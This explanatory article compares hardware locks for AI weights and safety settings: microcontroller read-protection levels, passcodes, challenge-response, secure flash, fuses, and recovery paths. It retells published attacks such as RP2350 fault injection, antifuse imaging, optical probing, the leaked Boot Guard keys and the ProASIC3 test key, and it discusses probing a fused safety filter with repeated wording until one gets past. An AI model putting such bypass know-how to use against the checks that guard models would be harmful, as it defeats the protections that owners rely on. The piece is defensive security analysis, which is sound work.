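At level 0, the chip is open. At level 1, an engineer with a debug connection can't read the flash memory, the working memory or the backup registers. At level 2, the chip turns debugging off, always starts from its own flash, and makes its configuration settings read-only, including the one that records the level.

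Moving up a level takes one write to a configuration register. Moving down can require one of two 128-bit passcodes, which the device's maker chooses. The level-2 passcode, ST's OEM2KEY, controls the step from level 2 to level 1. The level-1 passcode, OEM1KEY, controls the step from level 1 to level 0. The maker can set both, either or neither:

| Passcodes set | Level 2 to level 1 | Level 1 to level 0 |
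|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never | Always allowed |
| Level-1 only | Never | Needs the level-1 passcode |
| Level-2 only | Needs the level-2 passcode | Always allowed |
| Both | Needs the level-2 passcode | Needs the level-1 passcode |

Going from level 1 to level 0 erases the whole user flash before the device reopens. Going from level 2 to level 1 erases no data, but the level-1 protections stay in force.

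Erasing the flash keeps its contents secret even if the maker sets no level-1 passcode, because a thief who steps down to level 0 finds an empty chip. The passcode adds protection for integrity and availability. Without it, anyone who can connect a debug probe to a level-1 device can wipe it and load their own firmware. On a small AI device, they could replace the model with one that has no safeguards.

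If a maker sets level 2 without first setting a level-2 passcode, the device stays at level 2 permanently, because level 2 makes the settings read-only. SEGGER, which makes programming tools, warns users about this in *ST STM32U0 Option Bytes Programming*. Raising the level needs no passcode, so malicious software that gained control of the settings on a level-1 device might be able to lock it at level 2 permanently.

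The level-2 passcode also leaves a small opening in a supposedly closed device. An engineer sends the passcode through the debug port while the chip is in reset, so the port must still accept input. When a developer asked on ST's forum how this could work with debugging disabled (RAltm, 2025), ST replied that at level 2 the port can only take in bits during reset, and the debugging circuit behind it is off. The opening is narrow, but a recoverable lock always needs some circuit that can receive the passcode.

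Unlike Infineon's passcode, both STM32U0 passcodes can be deactivated once the user has returned the device to level 0, as STMicroelectronics' *How to start with RDP for STM32U0 MCUs* shows. On the related STM32U3, according to STMicroelectronics, the owner can change a passcode but never clear it. The STM32U3 also has a one-time-programmable area that survives the return to level 0, when everything around it is erased. ST warns against storing secrets there, because returning to level 0 exposes them.

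### Guessing the passcode

Infineon's flash accepts one passcode attempt every 100 microseconds, give or take 20. Trying every 64-bit value at that rate would take

2^64 × 10^−4 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^15 seconds ≈ 58 million years,

which is also the figure in the datasheet. On average an attacker would find the passcode halfway through, after 29 million years. The tolerance on the delay moves this average between about 23 and 35 million years, which makes no practical difference.

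The calculation depends on the chip checking all 64 bits together. The passcode consists of four 16-bit words, and Infineon's chip reports a match only if all four are right. If a chip revealed which word was wrong, an attacker could solve the words one by one, in at most

4 × 2^16 = 262,144 tries,

or about 26 seconds. A designer who adds helpful error messages to a passcode check can therefore destroy it.

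The calculation also assumes that the maker chose the passcode at random. A 64-bit passcode can hold eight typed characters, so people may be tempted to use a word. At 100 microseconds a try, guessing eight random lower-case letters would take four months on average, and guessing an eight-digit number would take less than an hour and a half. Trying every passcode on a list of the million most popular choices would take 100 seconds. ST's tutorial uses a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s as its sample passcode. ST tells readers to choose a different one for their products, but some developers have presumably copied it anyway.

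ST's 128-bit passcodes don't need a delay to resist guessing. Finding a random 128-bit value would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average, even at a billion tries a second, which is far faster than anyone could send them through a debug port.

If the passcode is random, guessing poses almost no threat. The main risk is theft, since a stolen passcode works on the first try. Each time an engineer unlocks Infineon's chip, the passcode travels over the data lines between the processor and the memory, where someone with a probe can record it. Copies also exist in the factory's records and in the program that sends the passcode. If the maker gave every device the same passcode, an attacker may be able to extract it from one and use it on the others.

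A passcode can be stored on the same machine as the lock it opens. NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* describes software that sets passcodes on the data drives of the company's DGX AI servers, including the B200 and B300 models. On the older DGX A100, according to NVIDIA's *Managing the DGX A100 Self-Encrypting Drives*, the drives lock whenever they lose power, and the software keeps their passcodes in a password-protected vault on the server itself. A drive removed from the server is therefore locked, but someone who takes the whole server also gets the vault and needs only its password to unlock the drives.

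If someone steals the passcode, the owner of an STM32U3 can set a new one. Infineon's flash stores the passcode in one-time-programmable cells, so the owner can't change it, and the thief can use it until the owner replaces the chip.

### Challenges and signed requests

A fixed passcode is easy to steal because the owner reveals it every time they use it. Challenge-response avoids this. The chip sends a fresh random number, the person who wants access computes a reply from that number and a secret key, and the chip checks the reply. The key is never sent, and a recorded reply is useless the next time because the chip will send a different number. If the numbers are 128 bits long, the chance that a new one matches a particular recorded one is 1 in 2^128.

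The chip and the person unlocking it can share one secret key, or the person can hold a private key while the chip stores only the matching public key. The public-key version protects better against a thief with a laboratory, because the chip contains no secret that would let them answer a challenge. The thief could still defeat the lock by replacing the public key, so designers often fix that key, or its digest, in fuses.

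ST offers both a passcode and challenge-response on some newer microcontrollers, including the STM32H5 series. STMicroelectronics' *Getting started with debug authentication (DA) for STM32 MCUs* (2026) bases the scheme on a specification from Arm, the British company that designs the processors inside these chips. With a passcode, the chip simply compares what it receives with what the maker stored. STMicroelectronics' *Debug Authentication* sets out the longer procedure for certificates, which are signed statements of what the holder of a key may do:

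1. The host computer sends its certificate and asks for a particular action, such as reopening debug access.
2. The chip checks that the certificate fits the one the maker provisioned, and that the certificate allows that action.
3. The chip sends a challenge, and the host proves that it holds the private key.
4. The chip carries out the action.

Certificates also allow finer control than passcodes. On the STM32H5, a passcode permits only a full return to the open state, according to STMicroelectronics' *Debug Authentication for STM32H5*. A certificate can permit a partial return, a full return or debug access, and the maker can limit each certificate to some of these. A repair shop could therefore have a certificate that permits debugging but not a return to the open state.

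Challenge-response verifies who is asking only when it runs. An attacker with access to the connection could wait for a genuine engineer to pass the check and then insert their own commands, unless the chip also authenticates each command.

A signed request authenticates the command itself. To change the filter settings on one machine, for example, a developer writes a request that lists the machine, the digest of the new settings file and a request number, then signs it with a private key kept offline. The request can travel by any route, even through a compromised server, and the chip will make only the change it describes. Like a firmware version counter, the request number stops an attacker from restoring old settings by resending an old request.

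| | Fixed passcode | Challenge-response | Signed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the wire | The secret itself | A reply to one challenge | A command and its signature |
| Can an eavesdropper reuse it? | Yes, until the passcode changes | No | No, if the chip tracks request numbers |
| What it authorises | Whatever the unlocked chip allows | An action or an open session | One described change |
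| Must the key be available live? | Yes | Yes | No |

A signed request seems the best fit for weights and safety configuration, because an administrator, or an AI agent running on the machine, can deliver it without holding a secret that opens the lock. However, checking signatures takes much more circuitry or code than the small comparison circuit that checks a passcode, which leaves more room for bugs. The scheme also fails completely if someone steals the private key, although the developer can keep that key in one guarded place instead of sending it to every machine that needs maintenance.

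### Authenticated flash for AI devices

Winbond sells flash memory chips with such checks built in. Winbond's *The Role of Secure Flash Technology in Meeting Industry Certifications* recommends its W77Q chips for edge AI (models that run on devices such as cameras and cars instead of in data centres) and mentions backdoors and model tampering among the threats. An owner authorises changes with either a secret key shared with the chip or a private key whose matching public key the chip stores. Winbond is promoting its own product, but it says that secure flash is only one part of a system's security.

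Winbond's *W77Q Secure Flash Memory Security Target Lite*, which describes what an independent laboratory evaluated, covers the 2 MB and 4 MB versions. The memory has eight sections, and the owner can set each one to allow ordinary writes, forbid writes, or accept only authenticated writes. Each section has one key for reading and another for full access. A camera manufacturer could store the reading key in the camera's processor and keep the full-access key at its headquarters.

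To make a protected change, the manufacturer and the chip authenticate each other and agree on a new session key. For each transaction, they derive a new encryption key from the session key and a counter, and they attach an authentication code to each command. Recorded commands can't be reused because the counter has changed. The manufacturer can carry out this exchange through the camera's own processor, and Winbond designed it to stay secure even if an attacker controls that processor.

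Updates to boot code use a section split into two halves. The chip keeps the current version sealed in one half while the manufacturer fills the other with the new version. When the chip receives an authenticated command, it checks the new contents and their version number, then swaps the halves in a single step, so an interrupted download can't leave the device with half a program. The chip refuses a version number lower than the current one but accepts an equal one, so if a manufacturer gives two releases the same number, the chip won't prevent a return from the newer release to the older one.

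The laboratory tested the chips only against attackers with "basic" attack potential, so the certificate provides very little evidence that they would resist a state agency or a well-equipped thief. The evaluated chips are also much slower at reading encrypted and authenticated data, at up to 6 MB a second compared with up to 66 MB a second for unprotected data. At 6 MB a second, reading a full 4 MB chip takes less than a second, but reading a 70 GB model would take more than three hours.

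Newer versions hold up to 128 MB, and Winbond (2026) lists AI among their applications. Winbond's larger chips check updates with LMS, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that Caliptra also supports. Winbond's *Robust Security Solution for Trusted Boot and Firmware Resilience* states that each partition has its own keys. At 8 bits per weight, 128 MB holds a model of about 134 million weights, which might suit a camera or a voice-controlled appliance. For a large language model, the chip could hold the start-up code, the safety configuration and the signed list of digests, while ordinary drives hold the weights.

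### Losing the passcode

A passcode lock can be undone only while somebody has the passcode. If the owner of Infineon's flash selects password mode and then loses the passcode, nobody can open the master bit again or update the protected sectors. The device keeps working, because the lock doesn't block reading, but the contents of those sectors are as permanent as if the maker had deliberately burnt them into fuses.

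*How to regress from RDP level 2 to RDP level 0*, published in 2023 by the ST employee Pomabia, gives instructions for lowering the protection level on the STM32U5, a related chip family. One reader followed them and still couldn't reopen his chip. He wanted to avoid unsoldering it, so he asked whether a hardware pin or factory reset could reopen it, even if that erased the whole memory. Pomabia answered that a level-2 device without a level-2 passcode can't be reopened by hardware or software.

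The same discussion includes failures not caused by a lost passcode. Pomabia acknowledged a bug in ST's programming tool that forced users to run the unlocking step twice. Another user, who had set both passcodes, had no success with two chips until he updated his debug probe's firmware. SEGGER's *ST STM32U5 Option Bytes Programming* warns that its tool reports only that it has sent the passcode, not whether the passcode was right, so an owner may not be able to tell why unlocking failed. An owner who plans to rely on recovery in ten years should probably store the tools along with the passcode, and test the whole procedure on a spare device first.

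A setting can also block recovery even if the owner still has the passcode. On the STM32U0, combining level 1 with a lock on the start-up address turns debugging off. The device then can't return to level 0 unless its start-up code turns debugging back on, so ST requires developers to include that code.

Owners can also get locked out of chips that require a certificate. Mike123, a user of ST's forum, closed an STM32H573 evaluation board with a configuration made for a passcode while the chip was in the mode that requires a certificate. He had no matching certificate and was told on the forum that he couldn't reopen the board.

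Storage drives often have a less drastic remedy, which is to erase the data and keep using the hardware. On NVIDIA's network switches, an administrator can unlock a locked drive with a code specific to that drive, but doing so erases everything on it. Drives from the storage company NetApp can enter a state where they reject even the correct key, and the owner then has to erase them before using them again.

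For an AI server, wiping is often much better than a permanent lock. An operator running a published model can download the weights again and resume work the same day. But an operator who loses the passcode also loses any fine-tuned weights stored only on the locked drive.

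## How can a fuse lock fail?

A fuse lock has no passcode to steal or lose, but it can still fail in two ways. An attacker may get around it, or the owner may find a good reason to change the weights it protects and be unable to.

### The RP2350 challenge

Some of the best public evidence on getting around fuses comes from a contest to hack the RP2350, a microcontroller released in August 2024 by Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers. The chip keeps its security settings in antifuses. These settings control which processor cores may run, whether debug access is open, and whose signed firmware the chip will accept. The designers expected fault injection and built in defences against it. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they detect a disturbance in the supply voltage, and a small coprocessor double-checks important values and adds random delays, which make a fault harder to time.

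Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a 128-bit secret from the antifuses of a locked chip. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, nobody had managed it after a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

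*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX attack-research conference WOOT, describes all five attacks. Its *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* lists the equipment for each.

| Found by | Access and equipment | What the attack did |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | A specially prepared chip and voltage faults | Revived processor cores and debug access that fuses had disabled |
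| Marius Muench | An unmodified chip and voltage faults | Bypassed the signature check |
| Kévin Courdesses | A chip with its back exposed, and a laser | Bypassed the signature check |
| IOActive | A focused ion beam and an imaging laboratory | Read the fused bits directly, two at a time |
| Hextree | An unmodified chip and electromagnetic pulses | Bypassed the lock on reading the fuses |

All five attacks needed physical access to the chip, and none of them restored a burnt fuse. Four interfered with the circuits or code that use the fuses' values, and IOActive read the antifuses directly.

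Cullen disturbed the chip's power at start-up, while the chip was copying its settings out of the antifuses. The designers had anticipated this kind of attack, so the chip also reads a guard word, which has a fixed, known value and should come back wrong if the power has failed. During a power fault, however, the memory can keep returning the last value it read properly, which may be the guard word. The check then passes, and the chip uses the guard word as its security settings. In this chip, those settings turned on two cores that were supposed to stay off and opened debug access, through which Cullen could read the secret. The same fault would have been much less useful if the guard word had meant "debug access closed" when read as settings.

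Muench and Courdesses attacked the firmware check rather than the settings. The RP2350's start-up code can restart the chip at any chosen address, a feature that only verified firmware is supposed to use. Muench used a voltage fault to trigger this kind of restart and run his own unsigned code. The programmers had hardened the code that receives restart requests, but the function it passes them to did not check that they were valid. The glitch detectors missed the fault partly because Raspberry Pi had tuned them for the chip's normal clock speed, and this part of the start-up code runs on a slower clock. Muench spent several months on the attack and reported many failed approaches.

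Courdesses used a laser because a pulse of light doesn't disturb the supply voltage that the glitch detectors monitor. The fault he induced made the chip compute its digest over a genuine signed program and then run a different one. The signature and the fused digest of the public key were both correct, but the signature was for the genuine program.

Hextree's attack defeated a lock register. The fuses record which parts of the antifuse memory nobody may read, but the chip enforces these rules through volatile registers, and the start-up code has to copy the rules into them each time the chip starts. Two well-timed pulses kept one of the rules from taking effect. The attacker could then read the part of the memory that the rule protected, and could also burn more fuses in it.

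### Reading the antifuses themselves

Designers worry most about IOActive's result when a fuse holds a secret, such as a key that decrypts model weights. When an ion beam charges the memory, burnt and unburnt antifuse cells look different in an image. Engineers had thought antifuses were very hard to read from outside because the two kinds of cell otherwise look almost the same.

Neighbouring cells share a metal contact, so the image shows only whether at least one cell in each pair has been burnt. If a pair reads 0, both bits are 0. If it reads 1, the pair may be 01, 10 or 11. In a random 128-bit secret, about 48 of the 64 pairs read 1, which leaves roughly

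3^48 ≈ 8 × 10^22

possible secrets. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 2.5 million years, so Raspberry Pi was right to write that IOActive had "almost" extracted the data. The margin is thinner than it looks, because a pair that contains one secret bit and one blank cell gives the secret bit away immediately. An attacker might also learn to separate the cells in a pair by altering the circuit with the same beam.

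The suggested defence is to store each secret bit as a pair, with 01 for one value and 10 for the other. Every pair then reads as 1, so the image doesn't reveal the secret. This doubles the space needed, from 256 fuses to 512 for a 256-bit key. A digest of a public key doesn't need this protection. IOActive tested the imaging technique only on the RP2350's type of antifuse memory, but expects it to work on others.

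### Repairing a chip that has already shipped

Raspberry Pi could offer only partial protection to people who already owned the chip. Burning one more fuse disables the restart mode that Muench used. Burning two others disables the USB loader that Hextree's attack depended on, but also prevents the owner from updating the firmware over USB. Only a redesigned chip could stop Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks. Muench and colleagues' WOOT slides list fixes for all four fault-injection attacks in two later revisions, but chips already built into products keep their old circuits and read-only code.

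The company wrote that it had overestimated both its glitch detectors and how hard it is to inject several faults or build a laser rig. Some of its other defences have done better. In July 2025 it opened a second contest, against the hardened encryption code that the RP2350 uses at start-up. Almost six months later nobody had won, and the company removed one of the protections to make the contest easier, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026).

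It's hard to judge how far these results apply to AI accelerators. The RP2350 is a cheap general-purpose chip, and Raspberry Pi helped attackers by publishing its start-up code. The makers of a large GPU may have spent far more on defences, or may have spent less because they assumed it would always sit in a guarded building. But chips normally copy fuses into registers at power-up, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* describes this copying as a common target for fault injection. A researcher also used voltage faults to write fuses on an NVIDIA accelerator, which suggests that expensive chips aren't immune.

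Keysight, which tests chips for their makers, says that both voltage attacks need only cheap equipment and that someone could build them into a small add-on circuit that injects the fault automatically. Only the add-on's designer would need to be as patient as Muench, so people with little skill could buy it and carry out the attacks.

### Watching data through the back of a chip

A chip can keep a fused key secret and still leak the data that the key decrypts. In 2026 the chip maker AMD published two security bulletins about this problem in its 7-series FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer defines by loading a configuration file. Customers often encrypt the file to protect their designs.

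An attacker can get in through the back of the chip. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, with the bare silicon facing up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who takes off the lid and thins the silicon can watch transistors switch, or fire a laser at them, without touching the metal layers on the front, where designers usually put shields.

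In February, AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) credited seven academics with showing that an attacker could recover the unencrypted configuration by optically probing part of the circuitry that checks it for errors. AMD's September bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), concerns customers who decrypt part of their configuration in circuits they designed themselves. Antonio Saavedra, an outside researcher, read the decrypted data as it crossed an internal port on one Artix-7 chip. AMD believes other 7-series and Zynq-7000 devices are exposed in principle if they decrypt and load their configuration in the same way.

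AMD responded to both by saying that such attacks fall outside the threat model for these chips, meaning the attacks it designed them to resist. It advised customers to keep systems physically secure and, in riskier settings, to consider enclosures that detect tampering. This advice is reasonable for a company guarding its own equipment, but much less useful to an AI developer whose model runs on a customer's machine, because the customer who would have to secure the machine may be the attacker.

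Encrypted weights have the same weakness in principle, since a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Neither bulletin concerns weights, however, and a large model would be harder to extract because it is far larger than an FPGA's configuration file, which is typically megabytes in size. More realistic targets would be a filter's settings, a small model in a camera, or the decryption key, if the key ever crosses a part of the chip that an attacker can observe.

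On 12 November 2026 AMD announced three Versal TR (tamper-resistant) devices, designed to resist attacks through the back of the chip. According to the press release, which appears in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second layer of silicon, full of sensors, over the whole back of the main chip. If someone damages or removes this layer, the chip does not start. The devices also have a new glitch detector that can catch faults on two power supplies at once. They include AMD's AI Engines and can run up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so customers could use them to run AI models in vehicles or industrial equipment.

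In a footnote found by TechRadar, AMD acknowledges that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified physical attacks. AMD's product page doesn't publicly link to the documentation containing the details. Outside laboratories can't yet test the claim because AMD expects to send out the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. The announcement doesn't change AMD's position that physical attacks on its server processors are out of scope.

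A machine that refuses to start after tampering protects its secrets, but anyone who can get at the chip for a few minutes could permanently disable the machine.

The lock itself can also be flawed, as it was in the 7-series. TechRadar reports that in 2020 researchers disclosed Starbleed, a weakness that broke the encryption of these chips' configuration files. The researchers said that only replacing the chip would fix it.

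### A leaked key that the chips still trust

Intel Boot Guard, a start-up check for PCs, proved vulnerable because it depends on a file being kept safe. Each computer maker burns the digest of its own root public key into fuses in the chipset. The maker uses the matching private key to sign a short document called the key manifest, which names a second key. That key is used to sign the boot policy manifest, which contains the digest of the first piece of firmware that the processor may run. The maker can update both documents, but nobody can change the fused digest, according to the guide *Intel® Boot Guard*.

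In spring 2023, a ransomware gang called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and claimed to have taken 1.5 TB of data. When MSI didn't pay the $4 million ransom, the gang began posting the data online (Dark Reading, *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, 2023). Binarly, a firmware security company, searched the files and found the private halves of both Boot Guard keys.

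Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the Boot Guard keys affect 166 products and a separate set of firmware signing keys affects 57. Dark Reading and Duo had both reported 116 and 57 that May. Whichever count is right, anyone with the leaked keys can sign altered firmware for an affected product, and the chip will accept it as MSI's own. Binarly (2023) reported in November that researchers had confirmed this on a real MSI device.

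The fuses worked as designed. They set each chip to accept one root key, and the chips kept accepting it after thieves published it. If only the second key had leaked, MSI could have signed a new key manifest naming a replacement, though it would also have had to stop attackers from reinstalling the old manifest. But the root key leaked too, so no document MSI could sign would help, because the thieves could sign the same thing. Binarly believes that revoking such a key can take years and may be impossible by design.

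Attackers don't always need physical access either. Binarly found that the same leak contained keys for signing firmware update packages for some MSI products. With both sets of keys, an attacker with administrator rights can install altered firmware through the normal update tool, and the change survives reinstalling the operating system. Bud Broomhead, who runs the security company Viakoo, told Dark Reading the overall threat was still relatively low because of the number of steps involved.

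Intel and Binarly disagree about who was at fault. Intel pointed out that computer makers generate Boot Guard keys themselves. In *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, it added that, to its knowledge, none of its own production signing keys had ever leaked, although some test keys it had supplied to manufacturers had ended up in finished products. Binarly found the same Boot Guard keys in machines from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's own server line, and argued that written guidance is of little use if nobody checks the products that ship. Both accounts seem to be true. Manufacturers were careless with keys, and their mistakes could not be undone because fuses are permanent.

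It happened again when the laptop maker Clevo accidentally included Boot Guard private keys in a firmware package that anyone could download. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) warned that other brands use Clevo's firmware. Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but announced no public remedy.

Spare key slots and revocation fuses like Caliptra's would have let these companies replace their leaked keys, but only if they had stored the spare private keys separately. MSI kept keys for different purposes together in its source code, and a thief who copied the whole folder would also have gotten any spares stored there. An AI developer that fuses the digest of its signing key into thousands of machines takes on the same risk.

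### Phones that refused older software

In January 2026, owners of some OnePlus phones found that their phones would not start after they installed an older version of the software. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported enthusiasts' explanation that recent updates permanently raise the oldest version the phone will run. Ubergizmo (2026) reported that the update burns a fuse and that undoing this would apparently require replacing hardware. A developers' warning reproduced by 9to5Google said the unofficial tools people had used to repair phones that wouldn't start no longer worked.

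A week later, OnePlus confirmed that it had blocked downgrades from certain versions, in a statement in Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). The company called the block a temporary security measure and promised to lift it in the next routine update. It told customers who wanted an older version in the meantime to contact its service department. The affected models reportedly include the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15, and the Ace 5 series sold in China.

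OnePlus confirmed the block but didn't mention fuses in its statement, so it didn't confirm the mechanism. "Temporary" and "permanent" can both be accurate. OnePlus can't lower a fused version floor, but it could repackage older software with a higher security number and sign it again, and phones with the raised floor would accept it. Previously saved copies of the old software, and custom systems that hobbyists built before the update, would still fail.

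9to5Google notes that blocking old software has legitimate uses, but in this case it mostly affected owners who wanted a previous version back. An operator of AI systems could easily have the same problem, since a new model may do worse than the old one on the one task the operator cares about. If the update has already raised the minimum version recorded in the fuses, the operator has to ask the developer for a newly signed copy of the old model.

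### Ageing cryptography

Keeping the signing key secret doesn't help if someone finds a way to forge signatures without it. A designer who puts a signature scheme into read-only code is relying on it to stay secure for as long as the device is in use, which may be fifteen years for a car or a medical scanner.

HAWK is a recent example of how suddenly such a bet can go wrong. It had reached the third round of a search by NIST, the US standards agency, for additional signature schemes that can withstand quantum computers. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

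The attack roughly halves the block size, which is a measure of how large a problem the attacker has to solve to recover an equivalent of the private key. The work grows roughly exponentially with the block size, so halving it is devastating. A key that should have taken about 2^128 steps to recover would take something nearer 2^64, fewer by a factor of

2^128 / 2^64 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19.

Nobody had to recall anything, because HAWK was still a candidate and no production system depended on it. A manufacturer that had already written it into a chip's read-only code would have had to recall the chip.

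RSA with 1,024-bit keys, by contrast, was widely used for years and survives in older equipment. Schneier (2026) discusses a demonstration in which researchers forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without recovering the private key. This took 1,380 core-years of computing spread over five months, and a cluster of 10,000 cores could do the same work in about 50 days. The attack, based on an idea from 2007, works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that nearly all real systems add. But if a fuse-locked chip's permanent code checked unpadded signatures of this size, a forger could pass the check without the private key.

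Factoring the public key would be worse, since it yields the private key and defeats padding too. In 2026 a researcher named Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit test number. Scientific American stressed that this doesn't threaten current RSA keys, which have at least about 2,000 bits. But it does show that factoring is getting closer to 1,024 bits, which matters for a device with a key of that size in its fuses.

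Spare key slots don't help if the signature scheme itself is broken, because an attacker can then forge signatures for every key that uses it. Requiring two signatures from unrelated schemes gives more protection, since the attacker has to break both. Caliptra takes this approach, and AMD's Versal TR chips allow it.

A thief who copies encrypted weights today can keep the file until the cipher weakens, even if the device has been retired by then. Retiring the device does end the danger from a forged signature, which is useful only while somebody is still running the device. The theft of encrypted weights is less alarming because most models lose much of their commercial value within a few years and the AES cipher has held up well. The second attack in Anthropic's July post applies only to versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one.

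### A fault frozen into the model

Suppose a hospital has burnt the digest of its model into its machines, and doctors then discover that the model gives unsafe doses for small children. The machines will not load a corrected model, because its digest would be different. Unless the designer left a spare field for another digest, the hospital can only replace the hardware, restrict the model from outside, or retire the model.

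**Replacing the hardware** removes the fault completely, but it's slow and expensive, particularly if the chip is soldered to a board inside a certified medical device and the new version needs its own approval.

**Restricting the model from outside** is much quicker. The hospital could put a filter in front of the model that blocks every question about children's doses, and might have it running the same afternoon. But the filter is ordinary software that the fuses don't protect. An intruder who removes it gets the faulty model back, so for this fault the hospital is no better protected than it would be without the fuses. Every request also has to pass through the filter, which is simple to arrange when all requests go through one server but much harder on a bedside device with no network connection.

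**Retiring the model** is easy for a hospital with three machines, but a manufacturer that has sold 50,000 cameras can't switch off cameras that other people own, and some owners will never hear about the fault. Attestation can help if the cameras rely on an online service, because the service can refuse any device that reports the faulty model's digest. A camera that works offline will keep running the model until it breaks or its owner throws it away.

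People also look for ways past a frozen filter. An attacker can buy one device and test it at home for as long as they like. If one in 10,000 cleverly worded requests gets through, someone who tries 1,000 a day will succeed after ten days on average. If the developer can update the system, they may notice the trick and block it. A fused filter can't be updated, so the same wording will work on every identical device for years. If the filter wrongly blocks questions about a common medicine, that mistake lasts just as long, and doctors will have to work around it until the hospital replaces the device.

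## What risks does a recovery path add?

A recovery path is any authorised way to reopen a locked device or change what it protects. It would let the hospital correct the unsafe doses as soon as it had a better version of its model. But anyone who can use the path, or impersonate someone who is allowed to, has the owner's full power over the weights and settings, so the lock can't be more secure than its recovery path.

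Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of breaking the lock itself and, independently, a 5% chance of getting in through the recovery path. The chance that at least one of these works is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%.

Making the lock itself unbreakable would only reduce this to 5%.

### The ProASIC3 and its undocumented key

One of the most detailed public cases concerns the ProASIC3, a family of FPGAs designed by Actel, which Microsemi bought in 2010. The chips keep their configuration in flash memory inside the package, and Actel advertised that no method could read it back out. Customers used the chips in aircraft, power plants and medical equipment, among other things.

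Customers could protect the configuration with a passcode, which the chip required for rewriting or verifying the contents. They could also choose a permanent lock, which disabled writing and verification for good. Actel's documentation described a permanently locked chip as effectively one-time-programmable, so a customer who later found a bug would have to replace the chip.

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a second way into the chip. Sergei Skorobogatov worked at the University of Cambridge, and Christopher Woods at Quo Vadis Labs, which owned the patent on their measuring technique and so stood to gain from a striking result. They explored the chip's debug port, whose commands Actel hadn't published, and found hidden registers and a function that required a 128-bit key separate from the customer's passcode.

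The chip leaked both secrets while checking them, because its power consumption changed very slightly depending on whether a guess was right. Actel had hidden this signal well. With ordinary laboratory equipment, the researchers estimated, at least 32 consecutive bits of a guess would have to be right before the difference became visible, and each measurement would take about 15 seconds. Finding the bits would therefore take up to

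2^32 × 15 seconds ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,000 years.

Skorobogatov and Woods's own sensor measured a much narrower band of frequencies and so picked up far less noise. In their conference slides, they give an extraction time of 32 hours, or 15 minutes per bit, for either the customer's passcode or the hidden key, using less than $100 worth of components.

The hidden key unlocked factory settings that had been read-only. After working out what the control registers did, the researchers could also read the configuration. They recovered a configuration from an erased chip too, because flash cells keep faint traces of their old contents and the hidden registers made those traces readable. An AI device that relies on wiping its memory to protect a small model could have the same weakness if its chip has similar test functions.

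Extracting the key required physical access to a chip, but using it afterwards required only a connection to the debug port. The researchers said the same key worked on every ProASIC3, Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion chip. An attacker could therefore buy one chip, spend 32 hours extracting the key and use it on other people's equipment. Skorobogatov wrote in his University of Cambridge research log, *developing new technology for efficient side-channel analysis*, that many systems connect the debug port to a network for firmware updates, which could allow a remote attack. He also wrote that someone with the factory key could replace it with their own.

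Skorobogatov and Woods reported that fault injection could defeat even the permanent lock in minutes, less time than they needed to extract the passcode. They left out the details as beyond the scope of their paper, so this claim is harder to assess than their other claims.

### What Microsemi denied

A draft of the paper became public by accident in May 2012. Microsemi responded on 31 May that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as quoted in Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). It also said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings, because the researchers hadn't given it the technical details or access to their equipment.

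Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* quotes both sides. Microsemi said that the key opened an internal facility for factory testing. It said that it had disabled this facility in all shipped devices, but also that only the customer's passcode could open it on a chip the customer had programmed. These two statements are hard to reconcile, since a passcode can't open something that is completely disabled. Microsemi also pointed out that its highest security setting stops any passcode from working.

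The researchers replied that the customer's passcode guarded the test facility only if the customer also burned a special fuse that Actel and Microsemi hadn't told customers about. In September 2012 Skorobogatov wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. That is his account, and Microsemi did not confirm as much in its public statement.

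Several points remain in dispute:

- **Whether it was a backdoor.** The researchers argued that Actel had inserted it deliberately, citing traces in Actel's own design software. Robert Graham, a security researcher, thought it was more likely a debugging feature, perhaps part of a circuit design that Actel had bought from another company.
- **Which chips were exposed.** In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), Graham guessed that customers were shipping chips at a lower security level without realising it, in which case both sides could be right. SecurityWeek repeated a question from The Register about whether the researchers had tested a new chip or a used one.
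- **Whether military chips had the flaw.** The researchers tested an industrial part, because they couldn't buy military ones. They inferred that the military parts were also vulnerable because all grades share the same silicon design.

Early headlines blamed Chinese manufacturers. Skorobogatov denied ever making that claim in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* and blamed Actel instead, but Graham thought the researchers had encouraged the idea anyway.

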